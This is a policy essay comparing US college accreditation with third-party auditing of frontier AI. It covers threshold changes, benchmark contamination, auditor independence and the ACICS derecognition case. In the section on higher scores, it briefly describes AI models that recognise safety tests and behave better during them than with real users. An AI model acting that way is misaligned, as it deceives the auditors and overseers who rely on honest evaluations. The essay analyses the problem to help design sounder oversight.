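None of this evidence shows that accreditors caused grade inflation. Grades were rising in the 1960s, long before Congress required accreditors to have standards on student achievement. Harvard's teachers blame students, colleagues and the college itself. The U.S. Department of Education's *Addressing the Grade Inflation Collective Action Problem* also names students' "consumer demand" for high grades as a main cause.

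The accreditors of for-profit colleges were the most likely to set numerical targets, so if such targets caused grade inflation, grades should have risen most at those colleges. Denning and colleagues found instead that for-profit colleges were the only type where grades did not rise. This is weak evidence, because the earlier survey probably included only a few dozen students at these colleges.

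Accreditation may have slightly encouraged grade inflation, since easier grading raises completion rates and accreditors may count high completion in a college's favour. But accreditors punished low completion so rarely that easier grading would have done little to improve a college's standing with them. Denning and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is the wider policy focus on completion, including state funding tied to graduation. Grades rose somewhat more at public colleges, which is consistent with that explanation, although studies disagree about whether the funding itself produced more degrees.

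The evidence best supports the charge that accreditors failed to stop grade inflation. A reviewer who sees a rising completion rate cannot tell better teaching from easier marking without a constant measure of learning, such as a repeated exam. The large regional accreditors that the Inspector General examined did not require such a measure.

### Thresholds that developers can move

AI developers can raise their pass rates without improving safety by rewriting their own frameworks, which is more direct than grade inflation at colleges. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that gives useful weapons advice in more than 1% of trials, and a new model does so in 2%. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or raise the limit to 3%. An auditor who checks only whether the developer follows its framework would pass the developer either way.

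OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to checking first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to acknowledging the change publicly. The clause is evidence that competition could loosen a threshold, but not that it has done so.

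Some changes to a risk limit are reasonable, for instance when a developer learns that a test overstated the danger. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that a company's safety engineers and managers should not make that decision alone under the EU's AI Act. Until a government sets the limit, an auditor could apply both the old and new limits to each model and publish both verdicts, so that readers know whether the model passed only because the limit changed.

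A developer can also become more lenient without changing the wording of its standards. Harvard teachers gave As for most work despite the university's definition of an A. Phrases such as "acceptable risk" leave at least as much room for interpretation, so auditors should keep a record of borderline cases and how they decided them.

### Higher scores without a safer model

Test scores can rise through contamination, where a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new school maths problems to match those in a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Contamination is therefore worth testing for, but it may not explain every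 high score.

Selective reporting can inflate scores even without a leak. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 dangerous requests, and each version would refuse 80% of such requests in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.8 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 83%, if their errors are independent. If the developer publishes only that score, it will seem to have made progress.

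A developer can also publish the score of one version and release another. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one, which ranked much lower when LMArena added it. The ranking measured popularity, not safety, so the case is an example of the method but not evidence that any developer has inflated a safety score.

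The remaining possibility is that a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. Suppose it recognises 60% of the test requests and refuses all of them, but refuses 80% of the rest. Its score will be 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 80% = 92%, although it refuses only 80% of the same requests from ordinary users. New questions do not solve this if the model recognises the style or setting of a test. Transluce still has the best recent evidence that models adjust to whoever seems to be asking, but the average effect it found was far smaller than in this example.

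### A worked example

Suppose auditors examine 20 models a year for three years. They give each model a published test of dangerous requests and a hidden test of similar difficulty that never changes. To pass, a model must refuse a minimum share of the published requests, and the developers set that minimum.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate, published test | 80% | 90% | 90% |
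| Minimum needed to pass | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Models that pass | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| Average refusal rate, hidden test | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Models that refuse at least 90% on the hidden test | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The pass rate rises from 20% to 80%. In year 2, developers train their models on the published requests, and seven more models pass. In year 3, the scores stay the same, but the developers lower the minimum to 85%, and another five pass. In each year, only four models would have met the original standard on the hidden test.

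Someone who saw only the first three rows would notice the lower minimum in year 3 but would probably mistake the year 2 improvement for real progress. The hidden test serves the same purpose as the repeated science exams. It would not detect a model that recognises both tests, so auditors would also need to compare the model's scores with samples of real use.

### When clients compare auditors

An auditor's ratings could also drift upwards. If one firm rates a developer "adequate" and a rival rates similar developers "strong", the developer will prefer the rival. The first firm then has a reason to become more generous, especially if it depends on the developer's fees. Harvard's teachers faced much the same pressure, which one of them called "a race to the bottom", when they competed for students.

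There is no evidence yet that AI auditors' ratings have drifted, because frontier AI auditing is too new to have produced a long series of comparable ratings. If the first auditors record their ratings and reasons in a consistent form, researchers will be able to measure any drift later.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. A company could advertise a high level as if it were a good grade, although an audit at that level could still find serious weaknesses.

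### Which remedies would work

Held-out tests, which the developer has not seen, are the most useful remedy for inflated scores. They have to stay secret, and the auditor can expose them in a single use by sending the questions to the developer's servers. The auditor could instead run the model in an environment where the developer cannot read the questions. It should also replace part of the test every year, keeping the rest for comparison with earlier years. The new questions help to show whether the old ones have leaked.

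A common scale would stop auditors from using the same word for different findings. Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Harvard had a common scale and its teachers ignored it, so auditors would need worked examples of cases that just pass and just fail, as well as definitions.

Harvard's cap would be a poor model for AI. With six developers, a limit of 20% plus four would let five pass even if all six were dangerous. Percentile ranks have a similar flaw, because the least dangerous of six unsafe models would still rank first. Caps have also been hard to sustain. Claybaugh reports that faculty at Princeton and Wellesley voted to lift their limits on A's within ten years of introducing them.

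Publishing how often each auditor gives each rating could help developers find the most lenient firm. Cornell published the median grade for each course so that readers could put a student's grade in context. Students used the medians to find courses with generous grades, and the plan seemed to make grade inflation worse, according to Conversable Economist (2016). A table of auditors' ratings would be safer if developers could not choose their auditor, and more informative if it included each client's results on a hidden test. Without those results, readers could not tell whether an auditor with many favourable ratings was lenient or had careful clients.

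Having outsiders check auditors' standards addresses leniency more directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of the quality of audits and publish it. An accreditor of AI auditors could go further and give every auditor the same ten case files each year, including five with serious weaknesses known to the accreditor. Because the files are the same, an auditor that fails five developers is using a different standard from one that fails two.

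The accreditor could reuse some of the cases a few years later, with names and identifying details changed so that auditors do not recognise them. If an auditor then rates the same evidence more highly, its standards have slipped.

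## Who pays the examiner and who chooses it

An auditor has the most reason to lower its standards when a strict verdict would lose it a client. Colleges pay their accreditors and, within limits, choose them. Most plans for AI auditing would likewise have developers pay and choose their auditors.

### Dues, visit fees and unpaid reviewers

Colleges pay their accreditors annual dues, which typically rise with enrolment or spending. They pay separately for reviews, follow-up visits and decisions on major changes, such as opening a new campus. They also supply much of the labour through unpaid volunteers on visiting teams.

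A large accreditor can afford to expel a college. In 2010 the three largest regional accreditors had 2,222 colleges between them, an average of about 740 each. If all of them paid the same dues, expelling one would cost an accreditor about 0.14% of its income from dues. Even a college that paid ten times the average would account for little more than 1%.

Raising the standard for every college would cost an accreditor far more than acting against one. In Leschly and Guzman's study of accreditors' actions, about 22% of colleges had graduation rates below 40%. An accreditor with a similar membership that expelled all of them would lose roughly a fifth of its dues, and some of the remaining colleges might leave for a less demanding accreditor. Money therefore better explains why accreditors lack firm minimums than why they are lenient towards any one college.

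Colleges also help to govern their accreditors. Veterans Education Success, a non-profit that campaigns for student veterans, argues that colleges have captured accreditors through seats on their boards as well as through dues. In the two decades before 1992, some accreditors were formally part of associations that lobbied for colleges. Congress prohibited this, but college executives could still sit on accreditors' boards and visiting teams as individuals. The group does not measure how their presence affects accreditors' decisions, and executives bring useful knowledge of how colleges work. But the arrangement gives executives a say in whether to adopt stricter standards that their own colleges might fail.

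New accreditors can depend on their members even more. *5 Colleges Sign On as Founding Members of New Accreditor* (Knott, 2026) reports that leaders of five private colleges will sit on the board of the National Association for Academic Excellence and help refine its standards. If those five were its only members and paid equal dues, losing one would cost it 20% of its dues income. The public university systems that created the Commission for Public Higher Education will also be among its main customers. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states say they will switch to it.

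### Payment, choice and shared interests

Paying an examiner, choosing it and sharing staff or interests with it are separate sources of influence. A learner driver pays for a driving test but usually cannot pick the examiner, so the fee gives the examiner no reason to be lenient. METR takes no money from frontier developers, but a developer can still decide whether to give it access. An examiner chosen and paid by the government might still be lenient with a company because the examiner's staff used to work there or hoped to do so.

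The October 2026 rule on accreditation removes one of these conflicts, leaves some unchanged and makes others worse.

The Department of Education's August proposal leaves colleges paying the accreditors that judge them. Its financial safeguards mainly separate accreditors from trade associations. An accreditor must keep its dues separate from an association's and sign a statement certifying its independence whenever it applies for recognition. The accreditor's duty to limit costs to colleges could save students money, but a college might also use that duty to object to a thorough and expensive review.

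The rule gives colleges more choice of accreditor. The Higher Education Act requires a college that changes accreditor to show the Secretary reasonable cause. Under the rule, the Secretary will accept the college's reasons unless the college is trying to evade federal law, avoid or delay oversight, obtain student aid by misrepresentation or otherwise undermine the aid programmes. The college must announce the change on its website within ten business days and try to notify its students and recent graduates. The Secretary may not assign colleges to accreditors, favour one recognised accreditor over another, or hold up a college's aid solely because it has switched.

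These exceptions should stop the most blatant escapes. The Act also generally bars a college from student aid for 24 months if it loses its accreditation for cause, or gives up accreditation while under an order to show why it should keep it. But a college that expects a tough review can leave before its accreditor imposes any penalty and say that another accreditor suits its mission better. The Secretary would then have to prove a different motive. A college can also add a second accreditor, and under the proposal, probation with the first would not by itself make the college's reasons for doing so unreasonable.

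The rule on shared resources even bars accreditors from having offices in the same building as a related trade association, although they have until July 2028 to move. Blake reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association and the Association of Theological Schools are already planning to split from their accrediting arms.

The proposal's wording on voting is narrower than the Department's summary of it. It would bar people who help set an accreditor's standards from voting on standards or policies that affect a college where they are an officer, director or employee. Taken literally, even this narrower wording could keep college executives out of most votes on standards, since a standard normally applies to every member. The Department will have to clarify whether it intends this.

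The rule also makes peer review optional, because several negotiators wanted to let accreditors use experts who are not strictly peers. An accreditor that did so would rely less on people whose own colleges it will later review.

Trade associations may push accreditors for tougher entry requirements, while colleges usually want standards they can meet. The rule therefore firmly counters the pressure for overly demanding standards, and strengthens the colleges' position by making it easier for them to leave.

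### The argument about a race to the bottom

The administration wants more accreditors to compete for colleges. The U.S. Department of Education has awarded nearly $15 million in grants to support emerging accreditors and help colleges seek accreditation or change accreditor. The FTC (2026), which enforces federal competition law, strongly endorsed the proposed rule because it also wants more competition among accreditors.

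Veterans Education Success predicts that this will produce a "race to the bottom". A college whose students depend on federal aid has to be accredited. Any recognised institutional accreditor meets this requirement, and the group sees no meaningful difference in prestige between them. A college therefore gains nothing from a stricter accreditor and has every reason to choose the least demanding one. Accreditors can attract more members only by demanding less.

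The group compares this with bank supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could choose between federal regulators that were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, reportedly because it was the most lenient. Countrywide collapsed less than a year later. The office also supervised Washington Mutual and IndyMac, which both failed in 2008, and Congress abolished it in 2010.

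Countrywide is a good example of a company shopping for a lenient supervisor. It is weaker evidence that competition between regulators caused the crisis, since banks and investment firms under other supervisors also failed. The case also does not show how often colleges would shop for a lenient accreditor.

The Department of Education expects competition among accreditors to raise standards. Every accreditor must still meet the criteria for recognition, which in the Department's view set a minimum standard. Beyond that minimum, it expects colleges to want to prove their quality to students and employers, and accreditors to compete to provide the proof. At present, accreditors report only whether a college has passed or failed. A competitor could offer graded ratings, which would give students more information.

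To support this, the Department cites a 1999 economic model by Alessandro Lizzeri, in which a monopoly certifier reveals very little and competition leads certifiers to reveal more. The model assumes that certifiers follow the disclosure rules they announce, so it leaves out the leniency that critics fear. It also assumes that buyers pay more for quality once they can see it, but the federal government pays student aid on the same terms whichever recognised accreditor a college has, however demanding that accreditor is.

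The Department also cites a 2003 study of restaurants by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie. After Los Angeles County required restaurants to display their hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. But county inspectors awarded the grades, and restaurants could not choose a different inspector. The study is therefore good evidence for publishing detailed results, but not for letting restaurants choose who inspects them.

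Other parts of the rule weaken the Department's argument about reputation. The Department wants to eliminate the idea that one recognised accreditor is better than another, and the rule would stop colleges from rejecting a student's credits based on which recognised accreditor approved the student's previous college. Both changes could help students, who lose time and money when credits do not transfer. But they would also remove two of the rewards a college might get from choosing a demanding accreditor.

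The Department's better argument is that a choice of accreditors would make derecognition easier. If only one accreditor serves a type of college, withdrawing its recognition could leave hundreds of colleges without an accreditor. With several available, the Department expects officials to lose "any hesitation" about derecognising a bad one. If officials use that power, more choice could make the government stricter with accreditors, even if it made accreditors more lenient with colleges.

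### What little switching can tell

The Department of Education concedes part of the critics' case. In explaining its budget estimates, it says it recognised when it loosened the rules in 2019 that colleges with weaker results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies", while strong colleges could use the new flexibility to expand. It expected no significant overall change in how well students repaid their loans. It says fairly few colleges have since changed accreditor, and that it cannot easily separate the reform's effect from other changes in the same period.

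Few colleges have switched accreditors, which gives some reassurance that there was no mass move to lenient ones. But switching was expensive and needed federal approval, and the new rule is meant to reduce both obstacles. The Department accepts that too few colleges have switched for a rigorous study, and that those that switch may differ from the rest.

The threat of losing members can also influence an accreditor when no member leaves. The Department makes this point using the economist William Baumol's theory that the possibility of new competitors can discipline an established firm. It hopes that accreditors will cut costs and improve their service to keep their members. But they could just as easily drop a standard that several large members dislike, without any member switching.

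Limited competition has not made accreditors strict either. The Department found that the Higher Learning Commission accredits some colleges that graduate nearly all their students and others that graduate well under 20%. Since colleges with such low graduation rates are already accredited, it would be hard to show that more choice had ruined the system. Better evidence about competition comes from a market where thousands of private examiners carry out the same test.

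### Emissions testers in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Private garages there test cars for the state, and drivers choose which garage to use. A driver normally wants the car to pass, while the public wants the garage to keep polluting cars off the road.

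Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages appeared to use leniency to win business from established ones.

The study was observational, so areas with many garages might have had cleaner cars or different drivers, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for such differences. Competition is a more convincing explanation because garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a reason to pass more cars.

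The state also limited what garages could charge. Garages that could not attract drivers with lower prices had to offer something else, and many drivers wanted an easy pass. The results may therefore reflect the combination of free choice and restricted prices, and they do not show that competition always makes examiners lenient.

Accreditors can compete on price, but price is unlikely to matter much to a college. Roughly 5,900 eligible institutions share about $127 billion a year in federal grants and loans, an average of more than $21 million each. A college that might lose that much would be foolish to choose a strict accreditor to save a few thousand dollars in dues. The New York study supports the critics in the case of colleges near the pass mark.

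### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different way of choosing and paying examiners in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Under the existing system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

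The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings
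- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors made up numbers to show compliance.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not simply due to using more honest firms. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

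Because allocation was random, the new system very likely caused the improvement, but the experiment cannot show which of its parts mattered most. Auditors were assigned to factories and paid centrally, so a factory could no longer replace an honest auditor or withhold the fee. Some auditors had previously charged too little to take real measurements, and the higher fee made these affordable. Repeated readings meant that false reports might be exposed, and in the second year the accuracy bonus gave auditors a financial reason to report honestly.

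A government that copied only the central pool could not count on an 80% reduction in false reports, though it would have good evidence for adopting all the parts together. But auditing a factory is simpler than auditing an AI developer, because two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings.

No comparable experiment has varied who pays a college accreditor. But in both Gujarat and New York, when the examined party could choose its examiner, many examiners gave it the answer it wanted. In Gujarat, examiners became far more honest when the examined party could no longer choose or pay them.

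### An auditor with three clients

AI developers would have more influence over their auditors than an ordinary college has over its accreditor, because each auditor would have so few clients. In this illustration the accreditor is about the size of the largest regional ones, and the payments are invented:

| | Accreditor | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 740 | 3 |
| Average yearly payment | $20,000 | $4 million |
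| Yearly income from clients | $14.8 million | $12 million |
| Income lost if one client leaves | 0.14% | 33% |

Suppose the auditor employs 40 people at $250,000 each, so it spends $10 million a year and has $2 million left over. If one developer leaves, the auditor's income falls to $8 million, and it has to find another client or cut eight jobs. Everyone on the team would know this when deciding whether to fail that developer.

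The size of the firm in this example is realistic. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. They found that philanthropy and payments from frontier developers fund most of this work. They warn that the audit can turn into a rubber stamp when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate.

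A larger firm with many other clients would depend less on any one developer. A big accountancy or engineering company might earn only 1% of its income from AI audits. But the partner who runs the AI team may still depend on one or two developers for a bonus or promotion, and the firm may hope to sell those developers other services.

Under the September accord, the six companies hire their own auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that developers would typically also select and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act and similar state plans. Connecticut's pilot lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. Approval sets a minimum standard, as recognition does for accreditors, but a developer could still look for the most accommodating approved verifier.

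*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale of auditor independence. The lowest level is self-review, and the next is review by another team under the same management. The third is review by a separate organisation that the company pays, which is where most third-party audits of algorithms fall. The highest is review by an auditor that someone other than the company appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access.

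Control over access gives a developer a way to punish an auditor without changing its fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of losing access to future models may discourage evaluators from publishing damaging findings. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment, and sometimes get only days. A developer could make a strict auditor's next assignment harder by delaying its access or limiting how many requests it can send to the model.

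### When the auditor shares the developer's model

AI auditors can share AI models, as well as staff and offices, with the companies they examine. An auditor may use a model to read logs or mark test answers. If that model is the developer's own, or closely related to it, the auditor and the developer may miss the same fault.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a question of correlated errors. Let *p* be the probability that the developer misses a fault, *q* the probability that the auditor misses it, and *ρ* the correlation between the two misses. The probability that both miss it is

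*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose an AI developer and its auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults will get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% will. The auditor will then miss more than half of the faults the developer missed, so the audit will be much less useful than the auditor's 10% miss rate suggests.

Paying the auditor from public funds would not change this figure. The auditor would have to use a different model, or have people check a sample of its work. It should also disclose which models it used, just as accreditors must disclose their ties to trade associations.

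### Flat fees and a pooled levy

A flat fee stops a developer from offering more money to an auditor it likes, and stops auditors from winning work with prices too low to pay for proper tests. On its own, though, it could make auditors more lenient. The New York garages had limited control over their prices and still competed for drivers by passing their cars. A government should not fix AI auditors' fees while leaving developers free to choose between them.

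The fee would also have to reflect the amount of work. A developer with one model and simple safeguards needs less testing than one with several models and millions of users. A public body could set a few price bands in advance, with extra money for unexpected problems, so that an auditor who found something worrying could afford to investigate it.

With a pooled levy, developers pay into a common fund and a public body pays the auditors. Developers still bear the cost but cannot withhold money from a particular auditor. A levy of 0.1% on a company with revenue of $5 billion would raise $5 million a year. Six such companies would contribute $30 million a year, enough to fund three auditors of the size in the example above.

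Whoever controls the fund then has the power the developers gave up. An industry association might cut the budget of an auditor its members disliked, and a government department might do the same to one that embarrassed the administration. Setting the levy in law and paying auditors by published rules would reduce this danger. The fund would still do little good if developers chose their own auditors, since they could direct its money to the most lenient one.

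### Assigning auditors

The most direct way to stop developers from shopping around for an auditor is to have a public body assign one, and there is some evidence for this from Gujarat. The body would keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude any with ties to the developer and choose at random from the rest. The developer or the auditor could refuse the match only by giving a reason that the body accepted. Random selection would also make it harder for officials to send friendly auditors to companies they favour.

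The main obstacle to choosing auditors by lot is that there are too few of them. If only two teams can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and one has a conflict of interest, only one is left to choose. Auditors also differ in skill much more than people who measure smoke do. The public body could assign one auditor for governance and security and another for each specialised test. Small teams could then take part, and no firm would depend on a single large contract.

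An AI law could easily copy the Education Department's ban on assigning colleges to accreditors. That ban protects colleges from a government that might send its critics to a hostile examiner, and AI developers could raise the same concern with some justification. Selecting auditors at random and letting developers object to conflicts of interest would address most of that concern, while still preventing developers from choosing their own auditors.

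### Rotation and bans on other ties

Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one developer. Suppose an auditor serves a single three-year term, which the developer can end early only with the government's permission. The auditor then has no renewal to seek, although it may still want a good reputation with other developers. But it also has to leave just as it has learned how the company works. Staggering the terms of different specialists would preserve some of that knowledge. If the market had only three auditors, developers would just rotate among the same three.

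An audit firm should be banned from owning shares in the developer it audits, because it should not profit when its verdict raises the share price. The ban should also cover the people doing the audit, since many of them may have worked for developers and still hold shares or options in them. If the developer is private, these might be difficult to sell, so the firm would have to keep those people off that developer's audit.

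The prospect of a job with a developer can influence an auditor as much as a current investment in one. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent evaluation of frontier AI. A long waiting period would shrink that group, so barring people from auditing their former employer would be better than barring them from auditing any developer.

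Consulting work can undo the other remedies. Suppose a public body pays an auditor a flat $2 million to examine a developer, and the developer pays the same firm $8 million for advice on safety. The developer then provides 80% of the firm's income from the two contracts, and the firm may have to judge safeguards that it designed. Banning auditors from selling other services to a developer during the audit and for a year or two afterwards would deal with both problems.

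The ban should not stop an auditor from explaining a weakness or retesting a repair. Both are part of an audit, and the auditor should do them without charging the developer extra.

### Letting insurers choose

AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring verifiers. An insurer that accepts a lenient assessment has to pay if the model causes damage, so it has a reason to find a competent auditor and to charge more, or refuse cover, when safeguards are weak. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural employers of auditors, but they recommend no particular way of paying for audits because the evidence is so limited. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could sell audits or insurance.

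Insurance is most promising for losses that are fairly common and easy to prove in court, such as those from faulty code or leaked customer data. Insurers could compare developers' insurance claims and adjust premiums. A developer could still shop for a cheap policy, but an insurer that consistently underestimated the risk would lose money.

The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the insurer pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $50 million a year and the insurer $500,000. At $5 million a year, the safeguard would be well worth having, but the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

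Raising the limit would help only up to the amount of capital insurers were willing to risk. A single fault could also affect every developer using a similar method, so an insurer could not rely on one company's premiums to pay another's losses. And insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to price from.

Insurers can also protect themselves without making anything safer, by excluding the worst risks from the policy or arguing that the developer was not legally responsible. Insurers already have requests about AI exclusions pending with governments, according to Brundage and colleagues. A compulsory insurance law would need to specify which harms a policy must cover and who is liable for them. Otherwise, a developer could meet the requirement with a cheap policy that excluded the disasters lawmakers had in mind.

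Congress could rely on insurance for ordinary losses and let insurers choose the auditors in those cases. For risks that could exceed any insurer's capital, a public body would still have to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy.

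## Why sanctions come late

Even if a public body assigns and pays AI auditors, some of them will do poor work, and the government will have to remove the worst. It has found it hard to remove college accreditors, because ending an accreditor's recognition threatens the federal student aid of every college it approved, good or bad.

Suppose an accreditor approves 100 colleges, of which 20 are bad. If the Department of Education derecognises the accreditor, students at all 100 may lose their aid, and those at the 80 sound colleges will complain, as will their colleges. If the Department waits, next year's students at the 20 bad colleges will suffer, but they cannot complain now because they do not yet know that they will enrol there. Officials therefore have a strong reason to give the accreditor another chance. Accreditors can work this out too, and those whose colleges have more students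 have less reason to fear derecognition.

### The ACICS case

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) mainly accredited for-profit career colleges, including campuses of two large chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS* reports that both chains kept their ACICS accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and very low graduation rates.

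Corinthian closed its last campuses in April 2015. The Department had been watching ITT's finances more closely since 2014, but ACICS took until 2016 to conclude that ITT did not meet its standards and was unlikely to meet them. The Department then barred ITT from enrolling new students with federal aid, in an announcement reprinted in Yuma News Now's *Department of Education Bans ITT from Enrolling New Title IV Students*. ITT closed within weeks, in September 2016.

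Taxpayers bore much of the cost. In late 2016, Fox Business' *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses appeal to stay alive* reported that forgiving the loans of former Corinthian students could cost more than $3 billion, but in 2022 the Department announced it would cancel $5.8 billion owed by 560,000 Corinthian borrowers. It also announced that year that it would cancel $3.9 billion owed by 208,000 borrowers who had attended ITT. Those loans went back many years, so earlier action against ACICS would have prevented only some of the loss.

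On 22 September 2016 the senior Department official ended ACICS's recognition, as both the staff and NACIQI had recommended. ACICS appealed, arguing that the decision would hurt students. Secretary John King upheld the decision on 12 December and said that students' interests "are best served by proper application of the recognition criteria", as Horwitz reported for the Associated Press.

The decision put about 600,000 students at some 900 locations at risk of losing their aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Education's Withdrawal of Its Recognition of ACICS*. An article opposing the decision gave a much lower number in its headline (Lloyd's *Obama admin's witch hunt threatens 320,000 students' success*). The roughly 245 colleges that ACICS still accredited at the end of the year had received $4.76 billion in federal aid in 2015 (AACRAO's *ACICS-Accredited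 Colleges Meet Federal Deadline*, 2017).

These students kept their aid at first, because the Higher Education Act lets colleges stay in the aid programmes for up to 18 months after their accreditor loses recognition, and all of ACICS's remaining colleges applied to do so. The Department required these colleges to get its approval for major changes, such as opening a new location. It also barred any college that had not applied to another accreditor within 180 days from receiving aid for students who enrolled after that.

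Finding another accreditor was difficult. Department officials thought that only five or six of the 37 accreditors recognised for student aid could feasibly take these colleges, and that the weaker colleges might not get approval in time. Many states also required colleges to have a recognised accreditor, so some colleges risked losing their state licence immediately. A government that removes a private examiner has to do some of its work until a replacement arrives. The Department promised to monitor the colleges more closely itself "in the absence of a reliable accreditor" (U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department Establishes Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges*).

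The GI Bill, which pays for the education of former service members, had no 18-month rule of its own, and nobody had needed one before. Without one, payments to veterans at ACICS colleges could have stopped immediately, and some veterans might have had to return money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GI Bill Legislation Enacted in the 114th Congress*. Congress added an 18-month rule in Public Law 114-228, which the Senate passed only three days before the Department's September decision.

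ACICS sued, and the court refused to suspend the decision while it considered the case. On 23 March 2018, less than three months before the colleges' 18 months ran out, the court sent the decision back to the Department to consider new evidence. Secretary Betsy DeVos ordered a further review in April and restored ACICS's recognition later that year.

According to the U.S. Department of Education's chronology, the process began again in January 2021, when Department staff recommended ending ACICS's recognition. NACIQI agreed in March and the senior official in June, and ACICS appealed in July. ACICS remained recognised for another 13 months, until Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejected the appeal on 19 August 2022. The Secretary's office had no deadline for deciding appeals, as the Idaho Division of Veterans Services had told veterans in *ACICS Accreditation* (2016), during the first case.

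By then ACICS accredited only 27 schools with 3,800 students, according to the Department figures in Ferguson (2022). Some of its other colleges had moved to new accreditors and some had closed. The 27 schools received another 18 months of aid. Until they found a new accreditor, they could enrol only students who would finish within that time (Inside Higher Ed). In September ACICS, which counted 44 remaining institutions, announced that it would dissolve (ACICS 2022).

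Nearly six years passed between the first decision and the last. Fear of harming students does not fully explain the delay, since the court sent the case back over the Department's handling of the evidence and the Department changed its position under three different presidents. But the final decision, which completed the derecognition, affected less than 1% as many students as the first, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

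The first decision gave colleges a reason to leave ACICS even though the Department later reversed it, and most had left by 2022. Supporters of derecognition can fairly argue that a warning and 18 months of continued aid let many colleges move to another accreditor in an orderly way.

### A limit on growth for the cosmetology accreditor

In October 2026 the Department again chose between ending an accreditor's recognition and taking a milder step, this time with the National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts and Sciences (NACCAS), which accredits more than 1,000 cosmetology and similar programmes and institutions. Moody reports that one complaint was that NACCAS did not independently check whether other agencies had penalised its members.

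NACCAS argued that derecognition would be catastrophic for students because it accredited so many programmes. Nicholas Kent, the official who decided the case, rejected the idea that NACCAS was too big to fail. He wrote that its size made its poor oversight a greater risk to students and taxpayers, and suggested that it might have more members than it could monitor.

Even so, he only barred it from adding members, which halted about 300 applications, and gave it 12 months to correct its failings. He wrote that he believed it could. The decision is recent, and he may be right. The applicants have to wait or look elsewhere, however good they are.

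In June, Kent also gave a naturopathic accreditor another year of conditional recognition, although NACIQI had recommended ending its recognition. But he was stricter than NACIQI with the Council on Occupational Education, barring it from taking new members when the committee had asked only for more reports on its compliance. These few decisions are consistent with an official who avoids derecognition but is willing to use a smaller penalty.

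### Law schools and veterans

The American Bar Association's (ABA) accreditation council is the only federally recognised accreditor of law schools. The Department's staff recommended in August 2026 that the council lose recognition, and NACIQI deadlocked in September, as Moody (2026) reported in *Accreditation Panel Recommends Suspending APA, Punts on ABA*. Kent has until 23 December to decide.

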